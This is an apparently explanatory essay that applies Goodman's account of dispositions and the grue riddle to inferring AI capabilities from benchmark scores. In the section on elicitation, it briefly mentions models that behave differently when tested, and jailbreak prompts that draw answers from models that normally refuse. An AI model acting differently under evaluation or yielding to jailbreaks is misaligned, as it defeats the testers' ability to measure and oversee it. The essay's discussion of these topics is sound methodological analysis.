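# Goodman's account of dispositions as projections, and inference from tested to untested cases

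## What a disposition claim says beyond the test results

A disposition is something a thing can or would do, whether or not it ever does it. Sugar is soluble even while it is dry, and a window pane is fragile even if nobody hits it. Philosophers have long found such properties awkward. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) points out that nothing in an object's actual behaviour seems necessary for it to have the dispositions it has. Compared with features like size and shape, dispositions seem "ethereal", a word the entry takes from the philosopher Nelson Goodman.

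The American philosopher Nelson Goodman (1906–1998) developed his account of dispositions in the same body of work as his "new riddle of induction". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* (2014), the riddle is probably his most famous contribution, and it shows that the same observations can fit predictions that contradict each other. On his account of dispositions, people observe that some tested things bend under pressure and others do not, and they use the word "flexible" to extend that division to things nobody has pressed. The old puzzle about what dispositions are then becomes a question about which inferences from examined cases to unexamined ones are legitimate. Testers of AI models face the same question when they move from a score to a statement about what a model can do, and *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) applies Goodman's ideas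 directly to their benchmarks.

Goodman gives the account in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast*, published in London in 1954 and by Harvard University Press in 1955. Its first chapter began as a 1946 talk on counterfactual conditionals, which are statements about what would have happened if something else had happened. Goodman ended the talk without solving the problem they raise. The other three chapters are lectures he gave in London in 1953, and the first lecture takes a new approach to the problem by starting with dispositions.

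### A strip of metal and a set of physics problems

Suppose someone presses sixty of a workshop's hundred metal strips, and forty-one bend. If we say that these forty-one bent under pressure, we report an event in the history of each. We say more when we call them flexible, as we can see when someone also calls one of the forty unpressed strips flexible, even though it has never bent.

Claims about AI can go beyond test results in the same way. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) gave five AI agents (language models connected to programs that let them use tools) fifty unpublished problems in theoretical physics and graded their final answers. The best agent, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra running in a program named Codex, got 49 right with web search and 46 without it. These scores record only what happened on the test, but Chandra and colleagues conclude from them that the best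 current agents can reliably carry out the well-defined calculations that research in any branch of theoretical physics requires.

That conclusion covers a great many problems that nobody has put to any agent. It also goes beyond the record for the fifty problems that were tested. The researchers ran the full set only once per agent in each condition, and they warn that a model can give a different output on another run. Saying that GPT-6 Astra can solve a problem, when the record shows only that it solved the problem on one run, is therefore already a claim about runs that never took place. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, argue that benchmark results in AI testing generally are in practice inferences about capability, though people often present them as direct measurements, and that treating a score as evidence presupposes some theory of what capability is. *New Report* (2026), by statisticians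 at NIST, the United States' standards agency, similarly distinguishes a model's accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from its accuracy across the wider universe of similar questions, and warns that the two may differ.

Testers call one question or task an *item*, and a fixed set of items with a scoring rule a *benchmark*. *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, mostly uses "evaluation" for the set but notes that others say "benchmark". A *setting* is the conditions in which a model runs, including the prompt, the tools, the users, the site and any human review. In the physics study, the items were the fifty problems, and each agent attempted them in two settings, one with web search and one without.

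A *model version* is one particular build of a model, and several builds can share a product name. Under the Network's guide, evaluators should record both the version and the company that serves it. The same model may have materially different capabilities when served by different companies, for instance because one stores the model's numbers at lower precision or limits the length of its input. A score reported under the product name alone therefore leaves some doubt about which version and serving setup were tested.

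### Words for what happens and words for what can happen

Goodman first sorts predicates, the words and phrases that apply to some things and not to others, into two kinds. "Bends", "burns" and "dissolves" are *manifest* predicates, which we use to say that something specific actually happens to a thing. "Flexible", "inflammable" and "soluble" are *dispositional* predicates, which we use to say only what can happen to it. When we describe an AI, "answered item 12 correctly" is manifest and "can solve algebra problems" is dispositional.

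Many dispositional words end in "-ible" or "-able", but Goodman thought the class was much larger. A hard object is one that can resist scratching by most other objects. A red object is one that can look certain ways under certain lights, so a tomato in a dark cellar is still red. Even "cubical" is dispositional, since a cubical object is one that can fit set squares and measuring instruments in certain ways, whether or not anyone measures it. Almost every word for a lasting property of a thing is dispositional, and nearly all manifest words are words for events.

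Goodman's account raises the same problem for colour and shape as for flexibility. A critic who finds flexibility too mysterious to believe in therefore cannot avoid the problem by accepting only colour and shape. The contrast between dispositions and plain features like shape, with which the puzzle started, is weaker than it looked.

The line between dispositional predicates and others may depend on the language one chooses to start from, and Goodman did not insist that it exists in nature. He had taken a similar view in his doctoral thesis, where, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he agreed with Rudolf Carnap that the basic elements of a system are "a matter of choice". The problem of dispositions requires only some words about events that nobody in the discussion disputes. One can then ask how the other words get their application from these.

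What counts as manifest is relative, as the grading in the physics study illustrates. Chandra and colleagues at first marked GPT-6 Astra wrong on several problems it had solved, because the experts who supplied the problems had made subtle errors in their own solutions. The experts found and corrected these errors when they looked again. "Answered correctly" thus depends on an answer key, and a more cautious tester might count only "produced this number" as manifest and treat "correctly" as something to establish. For most purposes "answered correctly" can be treated as manifest, as long as nobody disputes the key. "Mathematical reasoning" cannot, and the Network's guide gives that phrase as an example of an abstract concept that no test measures directly.

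### "It always bends when pressed"

With the two sorts of word in hand, the obvious move is to define the dispositional ones by means of the manifest ones. A thing is flexible, one might say, if and only if it bends whenever it is under suitable pressure. Write P(x, t) for "x is under suitable pressure at time t", B(x, t) for "x bends at time t" and F(x) for "x is flexible", and the proposal is:

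F(x) ↔ for every time t, (P(x, t) → B(x, t))

The definition is attractive because its right-hand side mentions only pressings and bendings. The problem is that in ordinary logic a conditional of this kind counts as true whenever its first half is false. If nobody ever presses a rigid steel bar, P is false of it at every time, so each conditional is true and the definition makes the bar flexible. (The bar also satisfies "never bends when pressed", so a matching definition makes it rigid as well.) By the same reasoning, every AI model counts as both always solving and always failing the problems that nobody ever gives it.

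Goodman raises a second difficulty, about things whose condition changes. Suppose an object is stiff when cold and pliable otherwise. If someone presses it once on a freezing morning, it does not bend. "Always bends when pressed" is then permanently false of it, so under the definition it is not flexible, even in July. If nobody happens to press it in the cold, it counts as flexible, even in January. Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic's model in the physics study, provides a small parallel. It set up an equation incorrectly for one problem when it had no web access, but did not make that error when it had access. "Always solves this problem when given it" is therefore false of Opus 5.5, but that is a poor reason to say that it cannot solve the problem.

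Carnap had met the difficulty about untested things in the 1930s and settled for less than a definition. His formula, simplified, was:

P(x) → (F(x) ↔ B(x))

The definition can be revised to say that if x is tested, then x is flexible if and only if it bends. The revised definition no longer counts the untested rigid bar as flexible, but only because it doesn't apply to anything untested. It gives "flexible" a meaning for the sixty strips that somebody pressed and none for the forty on the shelf. People need the word mainly for the forty, so the revision removes most of the word's usefulness.

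### "It would bend if pressed"

The natural repair is to put the definition in the subjunctive, so that a thing is flexible if it *would* bend under suitable pressure. This excludes the steel bar, which would not bend, and determines whether each strip in the workshop is flexible. Goodman had two objections to this definition.

One problem with explaining dispositions through "would" statements is that these are just as hard to explain, a difficulty Goodman had discussed in a 1946 talk. Take "if that match had been scratched, it would have lit". A scratched match lights only if it is dry and well made and there is enough oxygen, so the statement tacitly relies on such background facts. It is hard to specify which facts it may rely on, because it is also a fact that the match did not light. If we combine that fact with the scratching and the other background facts except the match's dryness,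 we can "prove" that the match would have been damp if it had been scratched. To block this, we have to allow only those background facts that would still have held if the match had been scratched. That restriction contains another "would", so the explanation is circular.

A counterfactual also needs support from a general statement, and not every true general statement can provide it. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, "all pieces of copper conduct electricity" supports the claim that the thing in my hand would conduct electricity if it were copper. But "all men in this room are third sons", even if true, does not support the claim that another man would be a third son if he walked in. Anyone who explains "flexible" as "would bend" needs to explain this difference, and Goodman had no explanation in 1946.

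Goodman also objects that the conditional analysis gets cases wrong. A dry piece of wood in a chamber with no oxygen is still inflammable, yet it would not burn if somebody heated it there. The wood has the disposition even though the conditional is false. Goodman argues that the conditional is too strong because its truth depends on the surroundings as well as the wood, whereas "inflammable" concerns only the state of the wood.

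Opus 5.5 was once in the same position as that piece of wood. With web search, it repeatedly hit its output limit on another of the physics problems and produced no valid answer. Without web search, it solved the problem. On the evidence of that one run, "It would solve this problem if given it" was false when the model had web search, but few people would conclude that the model lost the ability when it was given web search.

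The first of these complaints is now dated. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the link between dispositions and counterfactuals was familiar from the start, but philosophers neglected it for decades, partly because of a strict empiricism and partly because they lacked a proper theory of what counterfactuals mean. Interest returned with the revival of the philosophy of possibility and necessity from the early 1970s. An older version of the entry lists Goodman among those who held that a disposition entails a "would" statement, or something very like it, which is hard to reconcile with his example of the piece of wood.

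A defender can also answer the case of the wood by adding oxygen to the condition, so that inflammable things are those that would burn if heated *in the presence of oxygen*. This works fairly well for wood because chemists know what burning requires. Nobody has the full list of conditions for a language model, though it would include the output limit and presumably the wording of the prompt. The Network's guide warns that a prompt poorly suited to a model reveals little about what the model could do with a better one, and evaluators put much effort into *elicitation*, the attempt to draw out a model's best performance. The phrase "suitable pressure" was always vague, and in AI testing most of the work is in determining which conditions are suitable.

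Harding and Sharadin (2024) still defend a "would" analysis in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, proposing that a model can do something if it would reliably succeed at it if it "tried". That may well be the right account of what "can" means, but it makes the truth of the claim depend on runs that did not take place, and a tester has only runs that did. It therefore leaves open Goodman's question of what justifies inferring from one to the other.

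### Actual occurrences only

Goodman therefore required any acceptable answer to show how people can assign dispositional words to things on the basis of actual occurrences alone. This rules out explanations that posit an occult power, such as a "flexibility" inside the strip of which nobody knows anything except that it makes the strip bend. It also rules out explanations that appeal to merely possible events, such as the bending that the strip on the shelf would have undergone in some situation that never arose. Goodman's list, early in the book, of things he will not accept without explanation includes powers, counterfactual assertions and possible but non-actual experiences.

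Goodman's condition allows that something real in a model causes its test responses, but whoever invokes such a cause must say what observable difference it makes, apart from the successes it is supposed to explain. This can seem too strict. Much of testing theory takes the opposite approach. The Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity*, for example, requires that the thing a test measures exist independently of the test, and that differences in it cause the differences in people's or models' responses. On that view, a test of reasoning is valid only if "reasoning" names something real in the model.

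The condition also limits the evidence for calling the strip on the shelf flexible. Nobody has ever pressed this strip, and possible pressings are not admissible. The evidence can include only what happened when people pressed other strips and what people can observe about this one, such as what metal it is. Goodman calls the step from this evidence to the word "flexible" projection, which is the application of a predicate beyond the cases already examined.

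## How to state a disposition claim as a projection

The phrases "flexes under suitable pressure" and "fails to flex under suitable pressure" divide the workshop's sixty pressed strips into two groups but don't apply to the forty on the shelf. "Flexible" and "inflexible" extend that division to all hundred. When we call a strip that flexed "flexible", we are placing it in a larger class of ordinary strips, some of which have flexed and some of which have not, rather than reporting a second, hidden fact about it.

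### From "bends" to "flexible"

Some things bend without being flexible, as a steel girder does in a severe fire, so "bends" is not quite the right word to start from. Goodman notes in a footnote that getting from "bends" to "flexible" takes two steps. The first narrows "bends" to "flexes" by dropping misleading cases like the girder. The second widens "flexes" to "flexible" by adding things that were never under suitable pressure.

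For the second step, we need to sort the strips on the shelf by a feature we can observe without pressing them, such as the composition of the metal. A feature used in this way is an *auxiliary predicate*. Once we have chosen one, we can call a strip flexible on the basis of actual fact, either because it flexed or because nobody pressed it and it has the feature.

Goodman treats talk of possible events in the same way. Suppose someone says that last night's train would have had an accident if a certain rail had been missing. There was no accident, so the statement seems to be about an event in some unrealised course of history. Goodman proposes that we instead apply a predicate to the actual train, calling it "accidentable" or, more fully, "rail-missing-accidentable". He concludes that "all possible worlds lie within the actual one". But "accidentable" is no clearer than the statement it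 replaces until somebody supplies the auxiliary predicate, so the proposal's usefulness depends on how well we can find one.

### Twelve rods

Suppose a workshop has twelve rods. Someone presses five; three flex and two do not. Metallurgists believe that flexible alloys show a certain line in their spectrum, so someone examines four of the other rods for it and finds it in three. Nobody has pressed or examined the last three rods.

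Write P(x) for "someone puts x under suitable pressure", B(x) for "x flexes", I(x) for "someone examines x for the line" and S(x) for "x shows the line". We can then define two words, F for "flexible" and N for "inflexible":

F(x) = (P(x) and B(x)) or (not P(x) and I(x) and S(x))

N(x) = (P(x) and not B(x)) or (not P(x) and I(x) and not S(x))

| Rods | Number | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| Pressed, flexed | 3 | flexible |
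| Pressed, did not flex | 2 | inflexible |
| Not pressed, line found | 3 | flexible |
| Not pressed, line looked for but absent | 1 | inflexible |
| Neither pressed nor examined | 3 | left open |

Under these definitions, six rods are flexible and three are inflexible. The definitions are *restricted* because neither word applies to the last three rods. In this usage, a rod can fail to be flexible without being inflexible.

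Carnap called his partial rule for "flexible" a reduction sentence, and for these rods he would need one for each test:

P(x) → (F(x) ↔ B(x))

I(x) → (F(x) ↔ S(x))

These reduction sentences classify the same nine rods in the same way and leave three open. Goodman objects that they do not let us eliminate the word "flexible". With the restricted definition, we can replace "flexible" wherever it occurs with a longer phrase about pressing, flexing and spectral lines. Reduction sentences provide no such phrase, so "flexible" becomes a new basic term that we have to accept without a full explanation. Goodman considers this a serious drawback, since a restricted definition can classify the rods in the same way.

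Carnap had a reason to accept this drawback. If someone later discovers that flexible rods ring at a lower pitch, Carnap can add a third sentence and keep the first two, whereas Goodman has to replace his definition with a longer one. Carnap's method therefore fits the way scientists add tests for a property while believing they are still studying the same one. But Goodman can revise his definition whenever he learns something, and until then it shows exactly which rods have been classified and on what grounds, which makes it more useful for reporting test results.

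Both methods can lead to contradictions when a rod undergoes both tests and the results conflict. Suppose someone examines one of the rods that flexed and finds no line. The rod is flexible by Carnap's first sentence and not flexible by his second. The two sentences were meant only to give "flexible" a meaning, but together they imply the empirical claim that any rod given both tests will flex if and only if it shows the line. This rod refutes that claim. A careless definition also fails. If "flexible" covers whatever flexed *or* showed the line, and "inflexible" covers whatever failed to flex *or* lacked the line, this rod is both.

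The restricted definitions avoid the contradiction because they include "not P(x)", so the spectral line counts only for rods that nobody has pressed. The rod stays flexible, and the totals do not change. This keeps the classification consistent, but four of the nine classifications depend on the line, which has failed the only check anyone has made of it.

### Why the choice of sign is a problem of induction

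Even before the clash, nothing in the workshop's records supported those four classifications. Nobody had both pressed and examined the same rod, so the records contained no evidence that the line goes with flexing. Definitions based on any other feature, such as having a price tag, would have sorted the rods just as neatly. A definition can fix how we use "flexible", but it cannot make a rod flex when somebody presses it. The only rods in the workshop that can show whether the line is a good sign are those that someone has both pressed and examined, which are also the ones that can produce a contradiction.

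Suppose instead that someone examines all five pressed rods and finds the line in the three that flexed and in neither of the others. The metallurgists' belief now has some support, but we want to apply it to rods that nobody has pressed. Goodman observes that the problem of dispositions now looks like the old problem of induction. He regards both as aspects of the general problem of when we may go from a given set of cases to a wider one.

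The line may not be the only feature that fits the results. Perhaps the three rods that flexed all came from the top shelf and the other two did not. Adding that an untested rod is flexible if it is the same kind as those that flexed does not help much, since we would still have to know which similarities make rods the same kind.

### Finks and masks

Goodman assumes that, among things under suitable pressure, "flexes" and "flexible" apply to exactly the same ones. If that is wrong, the projection starts from misclassified cases, and even a perfect auxiliary predicate will extend the error to untested things.

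The philosopher C. B. Martin described how a test can create or remove the disposition it is supposed to detect. In his example, which Hájek's *Minkish dispositions* quotes from a 1994 article, a dead wire is connected to a machine called an electro-fink. The machine detects when a conductor touches the wire and makes the wire live for as long as the contact lasts. The wire would therefore conduct if touched, although it is dead until then. On its reverse cycle, the machine makes a live wire dead whenever a conductor touches it, so the wire would not conduct if touched, although it is live until then.

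Lewis (1997), in *Finkish Dispositions*, calls a disposition *finkish* if it would vanish as soon as someone tested it. Lewis argues that the disposition need not vanish instantly to prevent the response, because many responses take time and can stop halfway if the disposition disappears soon enough. An electro-fink on its reverse cycle could then simply be a fast circuit breaker, which cuts the current before it has flowed long enough to electrocute anyone.

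A rod might be made of an alloy that stiffens within a millisecond of being pressed. When someone presses it, it fails to flex, so it is inflexible under the restricted definition, even though it was flexible a moment earlier. Goodman can reply that dispositions come and go, and that we should apply "flexible" to a rod *at a time*. Once the rod has stiffened, it is under pressure and inflexible, as the test indicates. He would still have to allow for the first millisecond, but he could require the pressure to last a little longer. The mistake is then to assume that the rod was also inflexible before anyone pressed it. That assumption is itself a projection, from the moment of the test to other moments, and a fink makes it false.

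A *mask*, which Alexander Bird calls an antidote, raises a harder problem because it leaves the disposition in place throughout. *Antidotes all the way down?* (Bird 2004) repeats an example from Bird's 1998 article, in which someone takes an antidote that changes the body's physiology and then swallows a fatal dose of poison. The person survives, although the poison is as poisonous as ever. Similarly, a flexible rod bolted to a steel splint does not flex when somebody presses it. Adding a time to the claim does not help, because the rod is still flexible during the test it fails.

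According to Bird, a fink removes the properties that underlie a thing's disposition, while a mask interferes with the surrounding conditions that the disposition needs. He admits that the line is sometimes hard to draw. An irascible man who takes a fast-acting calming drug whenever someone provokes him has a finkish temper. If he instead stops himself from answering back, he is still irascible but masks it.

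In Hájek's own counterexample, a glass has a 90 per cent chance of breaking when struck, but someone strikes it and it happens to survive. The glass is still fragile. This bears directly on Goodman's assumption, since the strike actually took place and nothing, such as a machine or an antidote, interfered with it. Hájek also describes a fragile glass with one strong spot, which survives because the blow happens to land there.

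### Can "suitable" take care of the exceptions?

The obvious defence of Goodman is that a rod in a splint is not under *suitable* pressure, so it counts as untested, like the rods on the shelf. Lewis similarly says we should define a poison as a substance disposed to kill if ingested *without its antidote*. He suspects that the choice between this definition and talk of masks may be only one between "styles of book-keeping". *Improving bird's antidotes* (2003) also argues that describing the stimulus more carefully can save the conditional analysis from Bird's cases, unless one also assumes that a thing's dispositions depend only on the thing itself.

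Lewis and Hájek disagree about that assumption. Lewis imagines a sorcerer who guards one fragile glass and will toughen it by magic if anyone strikes it. He holds that the glass has the same dispositions as others from its production line, because it is a perfect duplicate of them. Hájek agrees that the glass is fragile but denies that it is disposed to break when struck, and he proposes always including the environment in the description of the stimulus. Goodman sides with Lewis about ordinary words, since he says that dry wood stays inflammable in a chamber without oxygen. Whoever is right, Hájek's proposal is good practice for testers, because a result recorded with its conditions can be reinterpreted later.

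Bird argues that we cannot simply exclude every mask in advance, both because nobody knows all the antidotes and because different poisons work in different ways. Suppose we define a poison as something that kills people who have taken no antidote to any poison. A cobra then bites someone who has taken dimercaprol, an antidote to arsenic that does nothing against snake venom. The venom kills the victim, but we cannot use our definition to explain the death, since the victim had taken *an* antidote.

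A vague exclusion creates the opposite problem. Kowalenko (2003) warns in *The Goodman-Kripke Paradox* that any disposition claim comes out true if we may choose the ideal conditions to suit it. Cast iron is flexible if "suitable" conditions include white heat. If we call the pressure unsuitable whenever a rod fails to flex, no rod can count as inflexible.

Bird's objections are strong against someone who wants a complete definition of "poisonous". They are weaker against Goodman, who needs only to sort actual things and can correct his classification when someone discovers a new mask. But he does need a way to recognise an unsuitable test other than by its result. We can see a splint before anyone presses the rod, so we may exclude splinted rods. If a rod fails and we can find nothing unusual about the test, we should record the failure. Some of these failures will be due to undiscovered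 masks, and the record will be wrong about them.

Describing the test conditions more fully can't rule out Hájek's lucky glass, because only the outcome of that test was wrong. Instead, we have to change the manifest predicate, for example from "broke" to "broke in at least eight of ten strikes". With glasses this would require ten identical glasses, but a tester can put the same question to a model as often as the budget allows. A kind of glass that breaks in 90 per cent of strikes will still break fewer than eight times in about 7 per cent of such series, so a manifest predicate such as "flexes" and its dispositional counterpart "flexible" coincide only approximately.

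### Suitable conditions for a model

For an AI model, the parallel with the rods is closest if we sort problems. "The model solved it" is then a manifest predicate of problems given to the model, and "solvable by this model" is a dispositional predicate that also covers other problems. Saying that a model can solve algebra problems means roughly that most algebra problems are solvable by it.

A tester first has to decide what "this model" includes. Harding and Sharadin identify a language model with its core function, which takes a sequence of *tokens* (words or pieces of words) and scores every token that might come next. They treat everything else as background conditions, including the prompt, the method of choosing a token from the scores, any instructions the developer adds and any filter on the output. They also suggest that whatever stays fixed in every test can count as part of the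 model.

This decision can change the answer. Suppose a developer adds a filter that blocks all harmful outputs. The model and filter together cannot produce such an output, but Harding and Sharadin hold that the model on its own still can, and that the filter masks its ability. Someone who wants to know whether the public service is dangerous should ask about the combination, while someone worried that a thief might copy the model and run it without the filter should ask about the model alone.

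Many failures in tests of AI models have causes like the splint, such as a badly worded prompt, an output limit that cuts off the answer, or a refusal by the model. Harding and Sharadin point out that better prompts and better ways of choosing tokens raise scores on many tasks, and that "jailbreak" prompts get answers from models that normally refuse. It is natural to say that the model had the ability all along and that poor elicitation masked it.

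The tester can support that diagnosis by removing the supposed mask and retesting the model on the same problem. Success under a higher output limit, for instance, is evidence that the old limit was the obstacle, especially if it happens on several runs. If the model still fails, the tester has no good reason to speak of a mask. Bird's cobra example shows, though, that a tester can exclude too much. A tight output limit can prevent a long proof but not a one-word answer, so a rule that excludes every run under a tight limit would also discard valid successes.

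Elicitation can also work like Martin's original electro-fink and create the ability it is meant to reveal. *Fine-tuning*, a short period of further training, may bring out something the model could already do or teach it something new. Harding and Sharadin regard the fine-tuned model as a different model, but they think that success after very little fine-tuning, compared with the original training, is indirect evidence about the original model. In Goodman's terms, "succeeds after brief fine-tuning" is an auxiliary predicate, and testers would have to check it against models whose abilities they already know. Models that behave differently when they are tested are a counterpart to the reverse cycle.

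### Successes that should not count

Goodman's first step, from "bends" to "flexes", also matters for AI, because a model can get the right answer without doing what the tester has in mind. Harding and Sharadin cite work from 2019 on BERT, an early language model that did well on standard tests of whether one statement follows from others. Simple shortcuts largely explained its scores, such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises. BERT did worse on problems designed to make these shortcuts fail. Harding and Sharadin also cite a study which found that GPT-4 had largely memorised a well-known dataset of causes and effects.

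To separate such cases, Harding and Sharadin ask whether the output is best explained by its being "directed at" the task. They call this "trying", without assuming that the model has intentions. They propose a two-part test. If a model is really adding when it answers "57" to "What is 23 + 34?", its answer should change when the tester replaces 23 with 24, and stay the same when the tester asks for "the sum of 23 and 34". A model told to answer 57 to everything fails the first part.

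Whether a success is misleading can depend on how far we mean to project it. Harding and Sharadin imagine an expert named Kevin who identifies forged Ming vases only because he has memorised the vases he has seen. He lacks the general ability to spot forgeries, but he can work well for an auctioneer who sells only those vases. Likewise, a model that has memorised the answers to a fixed list of customer questions can answer those questions. The tester must therefore settle the claim's range before deciding which results to drop.

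### "If it tried"

On Harding and Sharadin's full account, a model is able to do a task if there is *some* set of background conditions in which it reliably succeeds across the relevant questions whenever it tries. To apply the account, a tester chooses many questions and several sets of conditions, runs the model, discards the outputs that were not attempts, and measures how often the rest succeed. If the success rate is high enough in any set of conditions, the model has the ability.

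In practice this is close to Goodman's account, since the tester gives the model altered questions and records what it actually does. Discarding non-attempts serves much the same purpose as replacing "bends" with "flexes". It also helps address Kowalenko's worry about ideal conditions. If a tester puts the answer in the prompt, the model may succeed by copying it, but that output does not count because it was not an attempt at the task.

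The two accounts differ more over negative results. Success under one set of conditions is enough to show that a model has an ability, but to show that it lacks one we would have to rule out every set, including prompts that nobody has thought of. The procedure tries only several, so "this model cannot do it" is always a projection from the conditions that testers tried to those they did not. A cautious tester would report which conditions they tried and how hard they looked for better ones.

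Discarding outputs can also weaken the evidence. Suppose a model's outputs count as attempts on only eight of a hundred questions, and all eight are correct. Its success rate is 100 per cent, but those eight questions may be unusually easy. Harding and Sharadin accept that the evidence is weaker when a model tries only a narrow range of questions. A report should therefore give the number of discarded outputs alongside the score.

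The hardest case for their account is a model that never tries. Developers train models on human preferences so that, among other things, they refuse harmful requests. Harding and Sharadin argue that this training mostly changes how often a model tries and leaves its abilities intact, since clever prompts or a little fine-tuning can undo it. But suppose the training worked so well that no prompt could make the model attempt hate speech. We would want to say that it had lost the ability, even though it might still succeed if it tried. They amend their account so that a model is able to do something only if some action that would lead to it is "practically available", meaning the model has a real probability of producing the necessary text.

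On Goodman's approach, this model is like a rod that nobody can get into the press. There are no direct results, so any claim about its ability has to depend on an auxiliary predicate, such as how the model behaves after fine-tuning. If the testers have no such predicate that they trust, they should leave the question open.

The question of suitable conditions also arises when comparing models. Harding and Sharadin argue that giving every model the same prompt is unfair, since a prompt that suits one may hold another back, and that testers should find the best conditions for each. HELM, a large evaluation project from 2022, used the same prompts for all models on the ground that prompts are part of how users behave. Each policy suits a different claim. Someone assessing whether a model could help to make a weapon needs to know its best performance, while a company whose customers type plain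 questions needs to know how well the model answers those.

### A hundred algebra problems

Suppose a tester has a hundred algebra problems and gives forty of them to a model, with the prompt and output limit fixed in advance. The model solves thirty-one and fails nine. When the tester changes the numbers in the solved problems, the model repeats its old answer to two of them, which suggests it memorised those answers. Three of the failed attempts stopped at the output limit. The tester sets these five results aside, leaving twenty-nine problems solved and six failed, and treats those five problems as untested until someone runs them again under better conditions.

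That makes sixty-five problems without a usable result. The tester notices that all twenty-nine solved problems have at most three unknowns and all six failed ones have more, and so uses "has at most three unknowns" as the auxiliary predicate. Of the sixty-five, thirty-eight have at most three unknowns and seven have more. The other twenty are word problems in which the number of unknowns depends on how one sets them up, so the tester leaves them open. Including the tested problems, the tester classifies sixty-seven as solvable by the model and thirteen as not solvable.

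This tester is better off than the workshop was at first, because the sign has fitted thirty-five problems with known results. But the problems with more unknowns are probably also longer, so "takes up at most four lines" might fit the same thirty-five results just as well. The two signs would then lead to different predictions about any untested problem that is longer than four lines but has only two unknowns.

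## How to find rival claims that fit the same tests

"Has at most three unknowns" and "takes up at most four lines" both fit the algebra tester's thirty-five results, so those results give no reason to prefer one sign to the other. Goodman thought every inference from examined cases faces this difficulty. Whatever we have observed, we can construct *rival projections*, hypotheses that agree on every case examined so far but disagree on some other case. He published the point in 1946 and gave it the form philosophers call the new riddle of induction in the third chapter of *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast*.

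### Green and grue

Suppose that all the emeralds anyone has examined are green. Each one seems to support the hypothesis that all emeralds are green. Now pick a future time t, such as the start of 2040, and write E(x) for "someone examines x before t". Goodman introduces the word *grue*, which applies to green things that someone examines before t and to blue things that nobody examines before t:

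Grue(x) = (E(x) and Green(x)) or (not E(x) and Blue(x))

Since t has not arrived, E is true of every emerald examined so far. All of these emeralds are green, so they are all grue too. If they support "all emeralds are green" simply because they are instances of it, they support "all emeralds are grue" just as well. But an emerald first examined after t will be green if all emeralds are green, and blue if all emeralds are grue.

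The definition does not require any stone to change colour, since an emerald that miners dig up after t could have been blue all along. Some later versions do require a change. *Entrenchment and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox* (Dorst 2014) defines "grue at a time", so that a stone that is always grue turns from green to blue at midnight on the chosen date. The riddle arises on either definition.

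We could also define a word that applies to the remaining emeralds only if they are red, or transparent. Goodman points out that with a suitable predicate, the same observations would equally support any prediction about anything. Nobody expects blue emeralds, but it is difficult to say what is wrong with expecting them.

Dorst distinguishes between wanting a rule that sorts acceptable inductions from unacceptable ones and wanting a justification for relying on the inductions the rule accepts. Goodman wanted the rule, because he thought that we justify rules and particular inferences by adjusting them to each other until they agree, and that no further justification is available. Dorst notes that most philosophers want more than the rule. But even a sorting rule has to be informative. The rule "Project only *projectible* predicates", meaning those that can gain credibility for untested cases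 from confirmed ones, doesn't help someone who can recognise such predicates only by first deciding which inductions are good.

### Three filters that fail

Logical form cannot exclude "all emeralds are grue", because "all emeralds are green" has exactly the same form. This is a problem for Carl Hempel's attempt to define confirmation by form, much as logicians define valid deduction. The problem also arises without invented words. "All copper conducts electricity" and "all men in this room are third sons" share a form too, but only the copper claim supports "would" statements. Evidence also bears on them differently. If one piece of copper conducts, it is more credible that another piece will, whereas if one man in the room is a third son, we have learned nothing about the man next to him.

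A ban on hypotheses that name times, places or individuals is easy to evade, even if the trouble is that the sentence about third sons mentions a particular room and the definition of "grue" mentions a particular time. We can coin a single word for the men in this room and use it without mentioning the room. Extending the ban to every hypothesis *equivalent* to one that names a place would exclude far too much. In Goodman's example, "all grass is green" is equivalent to "all grass in London or elsewhere is green".

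Rudolf Carnap suggested trusting "purely qualitative" predicates, whose meaning involves no particular time, place or thing. This test would admit "green" and exclude "grue". Goodman doubted that anyone could tell which predicates are qualitative without already knowing which ones are suitable for induction. His other reply uses a second invented predicate, *bleen*. A thing is bleen if it is blue and someone examines it before t, or if it is green and nobody does.

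| | Examined before t | Not examined before t |
|---|---|---|
| Green thing | grue | bleen |
| Blue thing | bleen | grue |

Someone who had grown up with "grue" and "bleen" could read the table in the other direction and define our word from theirs:

Green(x) = (E(x) and Grue(x)) or (not E(x) and Bleen(x))

For that speaker, "green" is the word defined in terms of a time. So whether a predicate counts as qualitative depends on which words we start with.

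Richard Swinburne objected that the symmetry is incomplete. We can tell that a stone is green without knowing the date, but we cannot tell that it is grue without knowing whether t has passed. This difference does not depend on which words we define first, and it is a fair reason to prefer "green" to "grue". But it does little to help a tester choose between rival claims, because the rivals that matter in testing seldom involve dates. For example, anyone can count the lines in an algebra problem as easily as the unknowns, so Swinburne's objection gives no reason to prefer a claim about one to a claim about the other.

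### Emerubies

So far the odd word has been the one that describes the emeralds, but the word for the things described can be at fault instead. Goodman calls something an *emeruby* if it is an emerald that someone examines before t or a ruby that nobody examines before t. Every emeruby examined so far is green. If we project "all emerubies are green", we will expect every ruby first examined after t to be green. The mistake is to treat tested emeralds and untested rubies as one kind of thing, not to use the word "green".

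A broad noun can do the same in a claim about AI. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* gives the example of "legal tasks". The term covers both the tasks in a benchmark and the work of a law firm, so the benchmark score seems to apply to the firm. But the benchmark tasks may be questions about a supplied text, while a request at the firm may require someone to find current law, compare sources and write a memo with citations. If so, "the model does well on legal tasks" resembles the claim about emerubies, because all the evidence comes from one sort of case and much of the prediction concerns another.

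### Counting the rivals

Suppose a benchmark has fifty pass-or-fail items, and a tester has run a model on forty-five of them. The model could pass or fail each of the remaining five, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32 ways to complete the record. All thirty-two fit the forty-five results, whatever those were. For each untested item, the model passes in sixteen of the completions and fails in the other sixteen.

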